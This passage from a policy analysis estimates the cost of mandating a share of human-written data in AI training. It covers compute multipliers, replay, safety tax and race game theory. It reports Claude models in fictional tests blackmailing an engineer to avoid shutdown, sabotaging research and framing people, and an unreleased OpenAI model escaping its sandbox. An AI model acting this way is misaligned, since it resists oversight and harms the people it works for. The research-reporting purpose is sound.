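All the multipliers so far depend on FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages. On DCLM, the stronger human corpus that Roberts and colleagues also tried, the tax nearly vanished. The best mix, about 92 percent human, beat human text alone by 0.006 BPB. On FineWeb-Edu, the best mix beat human text alone by 0.0825 BPB, about fourteen times as much.

On DCLM's fitted curve, a gain of 0.006 BPB converts to a multiplier of about 1.1 at the budgets where the researchers measured it (around 10¹⁹ operations). If the gain stays the same size at 10²² operations, the multiplier is 1.24, compared with 32 on FineWeb-Edu. At 10²⁶ operations, the DCLM multiplier would be about 1.9, though extrapolating that far is uncertain.

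The choice of human text also matters more than the freedom to use rewrites. At 10²² operations, DCLM's fitted curve gives a loss of about 0.91 for human text alone, while the best mixture of FineWeb-Edu and rewrites scored 0.983. A developer barred from using synthetic text could therefore switch to DCLM and beat an unconstrained developer who stayed with FineWeb-Edu. By these curves, it would need only about a tenth of the computing to match that developer's loss. This is probably partly because the general-text benchmark includes social media and code, which FineWeb-Edu's educational pages cover badly.

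This is probably the study's most important result for anyone considering a floor, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The DCLM comparison used 40 small runs, with models of 550 and 669 million parameters, and measured the effect of rewrites only on general text. The tax with DCLM might still be large for mathematics and code, where a developer would most want synthetic data. The rewrites came from a small model using four styles, and a developer with better methods might gain more from rewriting. If the result holds, a 90 percent floor would require no extra computing on DCLM, compared with 27 percent more on FineWeb-Edu.

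Serious developers filter their human text with care, so their situation is closer to the DCLM case than to the FineWeb-Edu case. A fair guess for general text is that, with a floor of 90 percent, a well-supplied developer would need between 0 and 30 percent more pretraining compute at the scales tested so far. This guess doesn't apply to developers who have run short of good text.

### The limit set by supply

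A floor also limits how long a training run can be. If a developer has *T* human tokens and can usefully repeat them *e* times, it can feed the model at most *T* × *e* human tokens. These must make up at least a fraction *h* of the total *D*, so

D ≤ T × e / h

If there are 10 trillion good tokens of human text and a model can usefully train on them four times, a run can be up to 80 trillion tokens long with a floor of 50 percent, or about 44 trillion with a floor of 90 percent. A longer run would have to repeat human text past the point where it helps.

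In the experiment with only 5 billion human tokens, the best mixture at the largest budget was 29 percent human and scored about 1.165 BPB. The best tested mixture that a 50 percent floor would have allowed was 53 percent human. It repeated the human text almost ten times and scored 1.178, so the tax was about 0.013. Under a complete ban, with training stopped when the score was best, the tax was 0.076.

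More compute might not have closed that 0.013 gap. The 53 percent mixture scored 1.175 at the next smaller compute budget, slightly better than at the larger one, while the best mixture was still improving. The 0.003 difference between budgets could be noise, since each figure comes from a single run. But if the 53 percent mixture really had stopped improving, its tax can't be expressed as a compute multiplier, and the developer would need a larger model or more human text to close the gap.

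Whether frontier developers are close to this limit depends on how much human text exists. *Will we run out of data* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens. This figure counts only text good enough for training and already allows for repetition, so it corresponds to *T* × *e* in the formula. Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, gives a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

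| Human floor | Longest run, stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 trillion | 3,000 trillion | 10,000 trillion |
| 50% | 200 trillion | 600 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
| 90% | 111 trillion | 333 trillion | 1,111 trillion |

Above a floor of 50 percent, uncertainty about the stock matters far more than the choice of floor. Current runs seem to be well below all these limits. For example, K2-Horizon's smaller models were trained on 22 trillion tokens, of which up to 12 trillion were human. To reach a human share of 90 percent in a run of the same length, the developer would have needed 19.8 trillion human tokens, or fewer than two passes over the same human text. This assumes that the 12 trillion did not already include many repeats.

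Larger training runs do not necessarily use many more tokens. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, 10²⁶ operations is enough to train a model on about 18 trillion tokens. Developers often train smaller models on many more tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same number of operations is enough for about 58 trillion tokens.

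The limit is much lower for a developer that wants only the best text. If a tenth of the 300 trillion tokens meets its standard, a 50 percent floor allows 60 trillion tokens, barely enough for that longer run, and a 90 percent floor allows only 33 trillion. The developer would then have to lower its standard or train a larger model on less text. Either choice is a tax, though the sources give no way to estimate its size.

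Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the whole stock of human text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Since their June 2024 estimate, people have published a great deal of model-written text on the web. If a regulator excluded pages dated 2023 or later, as Roberts and colleagues did, the stock that counts as human would hardly grow.

### A token floor in reinforcement learning

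The arithmetic changes in reinforcement learning because the model writes nearly all the tokens. If the model writes *M* tokens of rollouts, a floor *h* requires adding *M* × h/(1 − h) human tokens. For 10 trillion rollout tokens and a floor of 10 percent, that is about 1.1 trillion human tokens.

The figure of 10 trillion is an assumption, since developers rarely publish such counts, but it is a reasonable size for a frontier run. Generating a token and then training on it takes about eight operations per parameter. A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token could therefore generate and train on about 12 trillion tokens with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of the 10²⁶ mentioned above.

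Suppose people had to write the human tokens afresh, at 1,300 tokens an hour (roughly 1,000 words, also an assumption).

| Floor on tokens | Human tokens needed | Hours of new writing | Extra computing if filled with old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 trillion | 78 million | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.1 trillion | 850 million | 8% |
| 25% | 3.3 trillion | 2.6 billion | 25% |
| 50% | 10 trillion | 7.7 billion | 75% |

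A 10 percent floor would take more than 400,000 people writing full time for a year. At $30 an hour, they would cost about $26 billion for a single training run. No developer would do this, so a rule requiring it would amount to a ban on large-scale reinforcement learning. This would hold even if the assumed writing speed and wage were each wrong by a factor of two.

Developers would instead use text they already have. A trillion tokens of old web pages is less than a tenth of the human text in K2-Horizon's corpus, so finding it would be easy. The main requirement is then the computing needed to train on it, given in the last column. A token of old text takes only six operations per parameter, because the model doesn't have to write it. At a floor of 10 percent, the stage grows by about 8 percent, a multiplier of 1.08. This assumes that the extra text neither improves nor damages what the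 model learns from its rollouts. Mixing in pretraining text helped InstructGPT keep its skills, but a floor of 50 percent might well make the training less effective.

The tax is probably lower than 8 percent when measured in chip time. Chips do less useful work per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because generating text one token at a time uses them inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent in pretraining. At the middle of both ranges, training on the old text would add about 4 percent to the stage's chip time.

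The same floor can therefore cost $26 billion or almost nothing, depending on whether old text counts toward it. The cheaper version, which counts old text, would also do little for the model's values, because the model would have trained on most of that text already.

Requiring a minimum share of human ratings would cost much less than requiring new human writing. In the hypothetical run described earlier, people gave 50,000 of the million ratings. Raising their share to half would take another 450,000 human ratings. At $1 to $10 each, these would cost $450,000 to $4.5 million, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Careful expert ratings would cost more.

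### How much of training is reinforcement learning?

The tax on a whole model depends on how a developer divides its computing between the stages of training. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a major shift in the leading models from ever-larger pretraining to large amounts of reinforcement learning applied to an existing model.

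The clearest figures come from Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant. Digital Applied, a marketing firm's blog, reports that Cursor's Composer 1.5 model used more computing in post-training than its base model had used in pretraining. For Composer 2.5, Digital Applied (2026) cites an outside estimate that post-training took about 85 percent of the total computing. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which another company had already pretrained, so post-training's share may be unusually high.

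Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ operations covers both stages together, so it doesn't settle the matter, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply to that post points out that the figure applies only to most of the year's models and that the largest may exceed it.

If pretraining takes half of the computing, a 90 percent floor with a multiplier of 1.27 adds about 13 percent to the computing for the whole run. If pretraining takes 15 percent, as the estimate for Composer 2.5 suggests, the increase is 4 percent. A token floor in reinforcement learning adds more when pretraining's share is smaller. With old text allowed, a 50 percent floor would add about 37 percent to the run in the first case and 64 percent in the second.

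Epoch AI finds that final training runs use a minority of developers' research and development computing, with the rest going to experiments and other work. If the final run uses a fifth of that computing, and half of the run is pretraining, a 90 percent floor adds less than 3 percent to the total. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because experiments would also have to follow the floor to be informative.

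### How many months would a developer lose?

Competing developers may care more about delay than about computing. If the effective computing available for a model grows by a factor *G* each year, counting both more chips and more efficient methods, then a developer with a multiplier *m* falls behind by

12 × log m / log G months

The table uses two assumed growth rates, one slow and one fast. Neither is a measurement.

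| Rule | Multiplier | Delay at 3× a year | Delay at 10× a year | Basis of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% floor, FineWeb-Edu | 1.06 | 0.6 months | 0.3 months | Fitted, close to tested runs |
| 90% floor, FineWeb-Edu | 1.27 | 2.6 months | 1.2 months | Fitted, close to tested runs |
| 90% floor, FineWeb-Edu, at 10²⁶ operations | 1.9 | 7 months | 3.4 months | Extrapolated 10,000-fold |
| No synthetic text, FineWeb-Edu | 32 | 38 months | 18 months | Extrapolated beyond the largest run |
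| No synthetic text, DCLM | 1.24 | 2.3 months | 1.1 months | Small runs, gain assumed constant |
| 10% of tokens in reinforcement learning, old text | 1.08 | 0.9 months | 0.4 months | Arithmetic from assumed costs |

The first five rows apply to pretraining on general text and the last to reinforcement learning. Faster progress shortens each delay, since a rival's lead in computing amounts to fewer months of growth when everyone's computing grows quickly. But each month of delay may matter more when progress is faster.

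Recent data from OpenAI show how unstable any conversion into time can be. The company published the prediction error of its pretrained models on its own code, in a measure called log-perplexity. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A floor that raised this measure by 0.01 would have cost OpenAI more than five months at the old pace and about three weeks at the new one. (The measure cannot be converted into the BPB figures used above.)

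The faster pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied all the accumulated progress at once. If so, the long-run pace lies between the two figures.

Pretraining loss also does not capture much of what makes a finished model capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to OpenAI, where he notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports his examples. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

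A developer under a pretraining floor could therefore make up some of its loss with more reinforcement learning. The cost is hard to estimate. Epoch AI describes the data on how reinforcement learning scales as thin, and the method has probably become more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. This option would lower the tax but shift training towards the stage that uses the least human-written data. Kaplan similarly warns that limits on pretraining loss could push developers to intensify reinforcement learning and add to the risks of misalignment.

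## Could a rule be designed to cost less?

A rule could be designed to cost less, because much of the expense of requiring a minimum share of human data comes from applying it to mathematics and code, or from counting tokens where people mainly contribute judgement. A rule that exempted those subjects, or that counted problems and ratings instead of tokens, would probably require a few percent more computing or a few million dollars. Replay, which mixes some original human text into later stages of training, is less expensive still, and its benefits can offset part of the expense. Human data may not be the best way to keep a model's values steady, because some of the best recent results in alignment training used model-written data.

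### Four rules on one training run

The imaginary run described earlier pretrains on 10 trillion tokens, 6 trillion of them human. Suppose 7 trillion are general text (4.8 trillion human) and 3 trillion are mathematics and code (1.2 trillion human). The developer chose these shares because they gave the best model. Post-training uses about 24 billion tokens, and people supply 80,000 of its 100,000 problems and 50,000 of its 1 million ratings.

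The table compares a floor of 80 percent in three versions with a rule that requires 10 percent replay.

| Rule | What the developer must change | Approximate cost | Human influence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of pretraining tokens | Replace 2 trillion synthetic tokens | Up to 6% more computing for general text, plus weaker mathematics and code | Most of the text the model first learns from |
| The same, exempting mathematics and code | Replace 0.8 trillion synthetic tokens | Up to 6% more computing for general text | Most of the general prose |
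| 80% of problems and 80% of ratings | Collect 750,000 more human ratings | $0.75 million to $7.5 million | Choice of tasks and judgement of answers |
| 10% replay in post-training | Add 2.7 billion tokens of old human text | About 0.03% more computing | Language and skills from pretraining |

The pretraining floor reduces capability mainly in mathematics and code. Based on interpolation between the four large runs of Roberts and colleagues, raising the share of human text from 40 to 80 percent increases the loss by roughly 0.05 BPB in both subjects. In general text, raising it from 68 to 80 percent increases the loss by only 0.0015 BPB. The gap is probably smaller for a developer whose human text includes more mathematics and code. A developer could also keep the share of human text in those subjects unchanged and make 97 percent of its general text human, but with the same web pages that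 would take roughly two or three times as much computing.

An exemption for mathematics and code may cover the area where a model's words first stop meaning what they appear to mean, although it seems to sacrifice little human influence over how the model treats people. Pope and his co-authors take one of their examples of semantic drift from mathematics. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can make a model's final answers more accurate while its written steps contain more mistakes, and people who supervise a model by reading its reasoning depend on those steps.

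A minimum for human ratings requires money and time rather than computing power. If each rating takes five minutes, 125 people would need about three months to do the extra ratings. In one earlier experiment, a few percent of the human ratings, collected on well-chosen cases, gave better results than a full set, so requiring a fixed number of ratings on hard cases might work better than requiring a share.

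Grading rules, or rubrics, provide the most human influence per word. If a run used 10,000 rubrics and an expert spent an hour on each at $100, having people write 80 percent of them would cost $800,000. A single document can even guide much of post-training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. Its listed authors include "several Claude models", so a regulator would have to decide whether even this document counts as human.

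Replay seems to add almost no computing here because the hypothetical run does so little reinforcement learning. If a developer used half its computing for reinforcement learning, 10 percent replay in that stage would add about 4 percent to the computing for the whole run.

### Replay and the InstructGPT result

Replay is a remedy for forgetting, the damage that training on something new tends to do to what a model learned before.

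Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used replay to build InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written. They then used reinforcement learning to raise its score from a reward model, which they had trained on the contractors' rankings. People much preferred the resulting answers, but the model got worse at reading comprehension and translation. The researchers called this loss an alignment tax. To reduce it, they added a term to the training objective:

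objective = reward − β × (drift from the imitation model) + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text)

The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary human text well, and γ sets the weight of that term. The table gives scores for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, when its prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning | With replay |
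|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday continuations) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Replaying a small share of human data restored most of the lost skills, and the contractors liked the answers about as much with replay as without it. The model trained on eight pretraining examples for every attempt it made, which doubled the training time of the reinforcement learning stage. The whole stage still took less than 2 percent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, so replay added about 1 percent.

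But the recovery was uneven. On DROP without worked examples, the score had fallen from 27.5 to 13.1, and replay raised it only to 15.2. Replay also made the model less truthful on a test of common misconceptions. With one type of prompt, the share of true answers fell from 94 to 61 percent, though the drops with other prompts were much smaller. This may be because human web text repeats many of those misconceptions.

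### How much replay, and must it be human?

Replay can also help a model learn the new material. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then trained them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. With the right amount of web text mixed into the second stage, the models learned as much as they would have from up to 7.5 million tokens without it. For code, the equivalent was only about 4.4 million tokens. In models with 8 billion parameters, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5 percent and question answering in Basque by 2 percent. Developers who pay experts for scarce material could use replay to recover some of the capability lost to a human share.

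No single percentage seems right for every case. Kotha and Liang found that replay stopped helping in code once three quarters of the specialised data had already appeared in pretraining. *CapTrack* (2026) compared post-training on legal material with and without replay and found mixed effects on forgetting, depending on the model, the skill and the training method. *Replay on Demand* (2026) avoids a fixed share by having the training algorithm select which old examples to repeat and how many. It still needs a pool of text that covers whatever the model should retain, though a substitute corpus worked fairly well when the original was unavailable. A rule could require developers to keep such a pool and measure what their models forget, without prescribing a percentage.

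Replay also has limits as a substitute for a pretraining floor. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that replay during continued pretraining did not replace the benefit of seeing specialised data early. If values work the same way, which none of these studies tested, replay could not make up for a pretraining corpus with too little good human text.

The replayed text doesn't have to come from people, either. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had a model generate its own replay text from an empty prompt, then penalised it for changing its predictions on that text. This nearly eliminated forgetting and worked as well as real pretraining text. In a separate test, they taught a small Llama model a hardware design language. Replaying human text from another developer's corpus through ordinary training caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because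 the model had to learn that unfamiliar text too. The models had at most about a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Ouyang and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on drift could not repair the damage to InstructGPT, even at 100 times its usual strength. But they applied the penalty to the model's answers to customers, while Marek and colleagues applied theirs to text resembling the pretraining data. Preserving skills seems to depend on the kind of text, not on who wrote it. Requiring replay text to be human would still sacrifice little capability, but the requirement would have to be justified by concerns about the model's values, since text a model generates for itself also preserves its biases.

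### Does safety training still cost reasoning ability?

Reasoning models can lose much more capability from alignment training than InstructGPT did. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
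| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on short, direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model very safe but left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers used only safety examples and mixed in no reasoning problems to preserve the skill. The choice of data also mattered. A reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only one point on a science test after training on the longer refusals, which another DeepSeek model had written, but its harmful answers also fell by less, from 50.7 to 42.1 percent.

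Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety data harms a model's reasoning when its style differs from the model's own, whether a person or another model wrote it. They therefore had the model restate each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the restated versions. Training on the original short refusals reduced average reasoning accuracy from 57.8 to 18.5 percent, while training on the restated ones reduced it only to 48.7 percent. The average safety score was lower with the restated examples, at 96.3 percent instead of 99.5.

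This result counts against a token floor in post-training. If unfamiliar wording causes the capability loss, requiring people to write the safety examples could make it worse, while letting the model reword them would turn human text into synthetic text. But Xie and colleagues did not compare human-written examples with examples from another model, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

By November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, had a method that they say effectively eliminates the tax. It trains on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, the algorithm works out the change to the model's parameters that would most improve safety, *s*, and the one that would most improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, it removes the part of *s* that works against *r*:

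new *s* = *s* − (min(0, *s*·*r*) / |*r*|²) × *r*

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with *s* = (3, −1) and *r* = (0, 1). Then *s*·*r* = −1, so the algorithm changes *s* to (3, 0), which improves safety without undoing any reasoning. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, but the researchers report that general reasoning held up in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

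An earlier survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), had concluded that existing remedies still left a slight loss of capability. Good methods now seem able to keep this loss small, though careless safety training can still greatly reduce capability. The newest remedy, from Sun and colleagues, uses little human data. Models write the example refusals and the grading guidelines, and a model also grades safety.

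### Synthetic data may align models better

Work at Anthropic challenges an assumption behind the case for a human floor so far, that human data is better for values even where it is worse for capability. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples, all written by Claude, and measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

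| Training examples | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasons for the behaviour | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples are the most impressive. In them, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, yet the model behaved better when it had to act for itself. It also did best in a broader automated audit, so it is less likely to have just learned to pass the test.

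To make these examples, Claude invented a difficult request based on a section of its constitution, improved the request and drafted an answer. It then rewrote the answer to fit that section more closely. Misaligned actions rose to 19 percent without this last step, so the quality of the answers mattered far more than their number.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. The improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

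Their explanation is awkward for supporters of a human floor. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction in which AI systems behave badly. In one scenario, Claude misbehaved more when the AI character had a different name, which fits this account. If they are right, people wrote some of the text that caused the problem, and a pretraining floor would not remove that text.

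The study had no human-written examples for comparison, so it doesn't show that Claude writes better alignment data than people do. Adding them would be affordable. At the 1,300 tokens an hour assumed earlier, people could write 3 million tokens of advice in about 2,300 hours, which would cost roughly $230,000 at $100 an hour. The scenarios were also fictional, and most of the experiments used smaller or older Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

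Anthropic has since been more cautious about alignment training in general. Jack Lindsey, writing for its interpretability team in December 2026, said that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, for instance, training on examples that closely resembled the test lowered the rate of misaligned actions on it without a matching improvement in the broader audit. Lindsey's remark weakens confidence in synthetic alignment data, but it doesn't favour human data, because it applies to all alignment training.

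### Who checks the writer?

Supporters of a human floor can reply that a model cannot independently check itself. If Claude has a flaw that it doesn't recognise, it may write that flaw into its successor's training data and then approve the result.

Human review is more useful when the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the model's. Suppose a model misses 20 percent of the flaws in a dataset, and a human reviewer also misses 20 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 4 percent of the flaws. If the reviewer were instead a second model that missed the same flaws as the first, 20 percent would still go undetected. Real reviewers' mistakes partly overlap with the model's, particularly if they rely on AI assistance.

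Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence of shared blind spots. Training examples selected with the preference model that Anthropic used to score Claude's answers gave worse results than examples selected with a judge model told exactly what to look for. They believe the preference model, like Claude, was poor at recognising proper behaviour in these situations.

But their main result also shows that a flawed model can write good training data. Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in 22 percent of the tests, yet training on the advice it wrote brought the rate down to about 1 percent. People helped by noticing the problem, designing the procedure and supplying much of the constitution. The researchers also chose Sonnet 4 as the writer partly because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to this misbehaviour. They could make that choice because they already had a test for the flaw,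 but a flaw that nobody has thought to test for might pass through the same procedure unnoticed.

The reply therefore supports human ratings, grading rules and tests more strongly than it supports human training text. A model can write most of its successor's training text if people independently check what the successor has learned. This would keep much of the benefit of synthetic alignment data with a modest loss of capability, but it depends on whether people can recognise the flaws.

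The evidence that synthetic data can improve alignment is stronger than the evidence that it passes on hidden flaws, because Kutasov and colleagues measured the improvement directly. But they did not test a chain of models in which each writes the alignment data for the next, which is the situation a human floor is meant to address.

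## Would competing developers accept a mandated share?

Competing developers would probably accept a mandated share of human data if it reduced their models' capabilities only slightly. They would accept a larger reduction only if the mandate also bound their rivals and someone checked compliance. Their record on other burdensome safety measures suggests the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have each accepted short delays on their own, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if its competitors did not.

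### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally strong developers compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profits from being first with a much better model. If both keep to the mandated share, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, for an expected value of 50. If one secretly uses more synthetic data, its chance rises to 52 percent, so its expected value rises by 2 and the honest developer's falls by 2. If both cheat, each has an expected value of 50 again.

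So far neither developer benefits from the floor. Now suppose that each developer that complies makes a shared disaster less likely, and that this reduction in risk is worth 1.5 to both.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 53 each | A gets 49.5, B gets 53.5 |
| A cheats | A gets 53.5, B gets 49.5 | 50 each |

Whatever B does, A gets 0.5 more by cheating, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore cheat and get 50, although both would have got 53 if they had complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that valued its own contribution to safety at more than 2 would comply without enforcement.

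A regulator can also change the outcome with a penalty. Leaving the safety benefit aside, cheating stops paying when

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from cheating

If the gain is 2 and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the penalty must be at least 20, a fifth of the prize. The table shows how this changes with the tax, assuming each month of delay lowers a developer's chance of winning by 2 percentage points.

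| Delay caused by the floor | Gain from cheating | Penalty needed at 10% detection | Penalty needed at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two weeks | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| One month | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Three months | 6 | 60 | 12 |
| Six months | 12 | 120 | 24 |

With a delay of six months and 10 percent detection, the penalty must be larger than the prize to deter cheating, and a regulator may be unable to collect that much. If it can only take the prize away from cheaters it catches, cheating is worth 0.9 × (50 + gain), and developers comply only if the gain is below about 5.6, which corresponds to a delay of just under three months. By the earlier estimates, a 90 percent floor on general text is within that limit, but only barely if the human text is mediocre and progress is slow. A ban on synthetic text could far exceed it.

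Developers would comply without policing if the required minimum were below the share of human data they would choose anyway. A minimum slightly above that share would need very little policing, because developers would gain so little by breaking it. But a minimum they already meet changes nothing at first. It starts to matter when cheaper rewriting or scarcer human text pushes their preferred share below it, and from then on it needs policing. A regulator that saw no need for inspections at the start would then have to introduce them just after developers had gained a reason to resist.

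Developers train one model after another, so cheating now can reduce their later payoffs. Suppose each developer complies until it catches the other cheating, then never complies again, and has a 10 percent chance of catching a cheater in each round. If there is always an 80 percent chance of another round, steady compliance is worth 265 under the payoffs above and steady cheating 262.5, so the floor holds without a fine. If the chance of another round is only 50 percent, cheating is worth slightly more, at 106.4 against 106. The threat of retaliation therefore weakens as developers believe the race is closer to ending. Afterimage, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), similarly did not expect Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to announce a mostly fake safety pause unless superintelligence were only a few months away, because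 until then the lost trust would outweigh the gain.

### Models of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the best-known formal account of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e*, the enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

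Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, so the leader can afford a safety level of up to

s = Δ / e

or 1, if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6. A lead of only 0.1 with full enmity raises the chance of disaster to 90 percent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that additional teams can increase the danger, and so can better knowledge of everyone's capabilities.

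Later models by Robert Trager and colleagues let each developer divide its resources between safety and performance. In those models, an advance that makes safety require fewer resources can lead developers to push performance further, which may cancel the safety benefit. A mandated minimum share of human data that barely reduced capability could have the same effect if developers treated it as permission to hand more of their research to AI models.

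*Racing to the Precipice* makes several assumptions that fit a mandated share of human data badly. It assumes that the winner takes everything, but several AI companies already earn large revenues at the same time. It also assumes a single race, with no later round in which to punish a cheater. Most importantly, it assumes the teams know that more safety means less risk, but nobody has shown that a higher human share reduces risk. Developers who doubt that it does would put the safety benefit in the game near zero, and then even an agreement that everyone kept would be worth nothing to them.

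A developer that cares about everyone's safety may still refuse to slow down alone if it trusts itself more than its rivals. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might see perhaps an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds very powerful AI first, but 60 percent if anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 percent, and stopping alone would lower it to 60. A human-data floor that cut Anthropic's chance of being first from 50 to 48 percent would lower the overall chance by only 0.4 points, and would be worth adopting alone if it made Anthropic's own AI a little over 0.8 points more likely to turn out well. A floor that cut the chance of being first to 40 percent would have to make a good outcome from Anthropic's AI 5 points more likely. The size of the capability loss therefore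 matters to conscientious developers as well as to selfish ones.

### Costly commitments kept, changed and dropped

The closest real test of a promise that could put a developer at a disadvantage is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed from 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

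The reasoning in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) closely resembles the game above. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, which means it withdrew its promise to pause before competition had tested it. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Some further commitments apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and still kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

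Anthropic kept the less expensive parts of its old policy. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) reports that it introduced one set of safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost, mainly to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. But Anthropic found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than expected, because tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed one. The share of human data in training would be easier to measure than a model's ability to help build a weapon, if developers first agreed on what counts as human data.

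OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites concerns about a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities.

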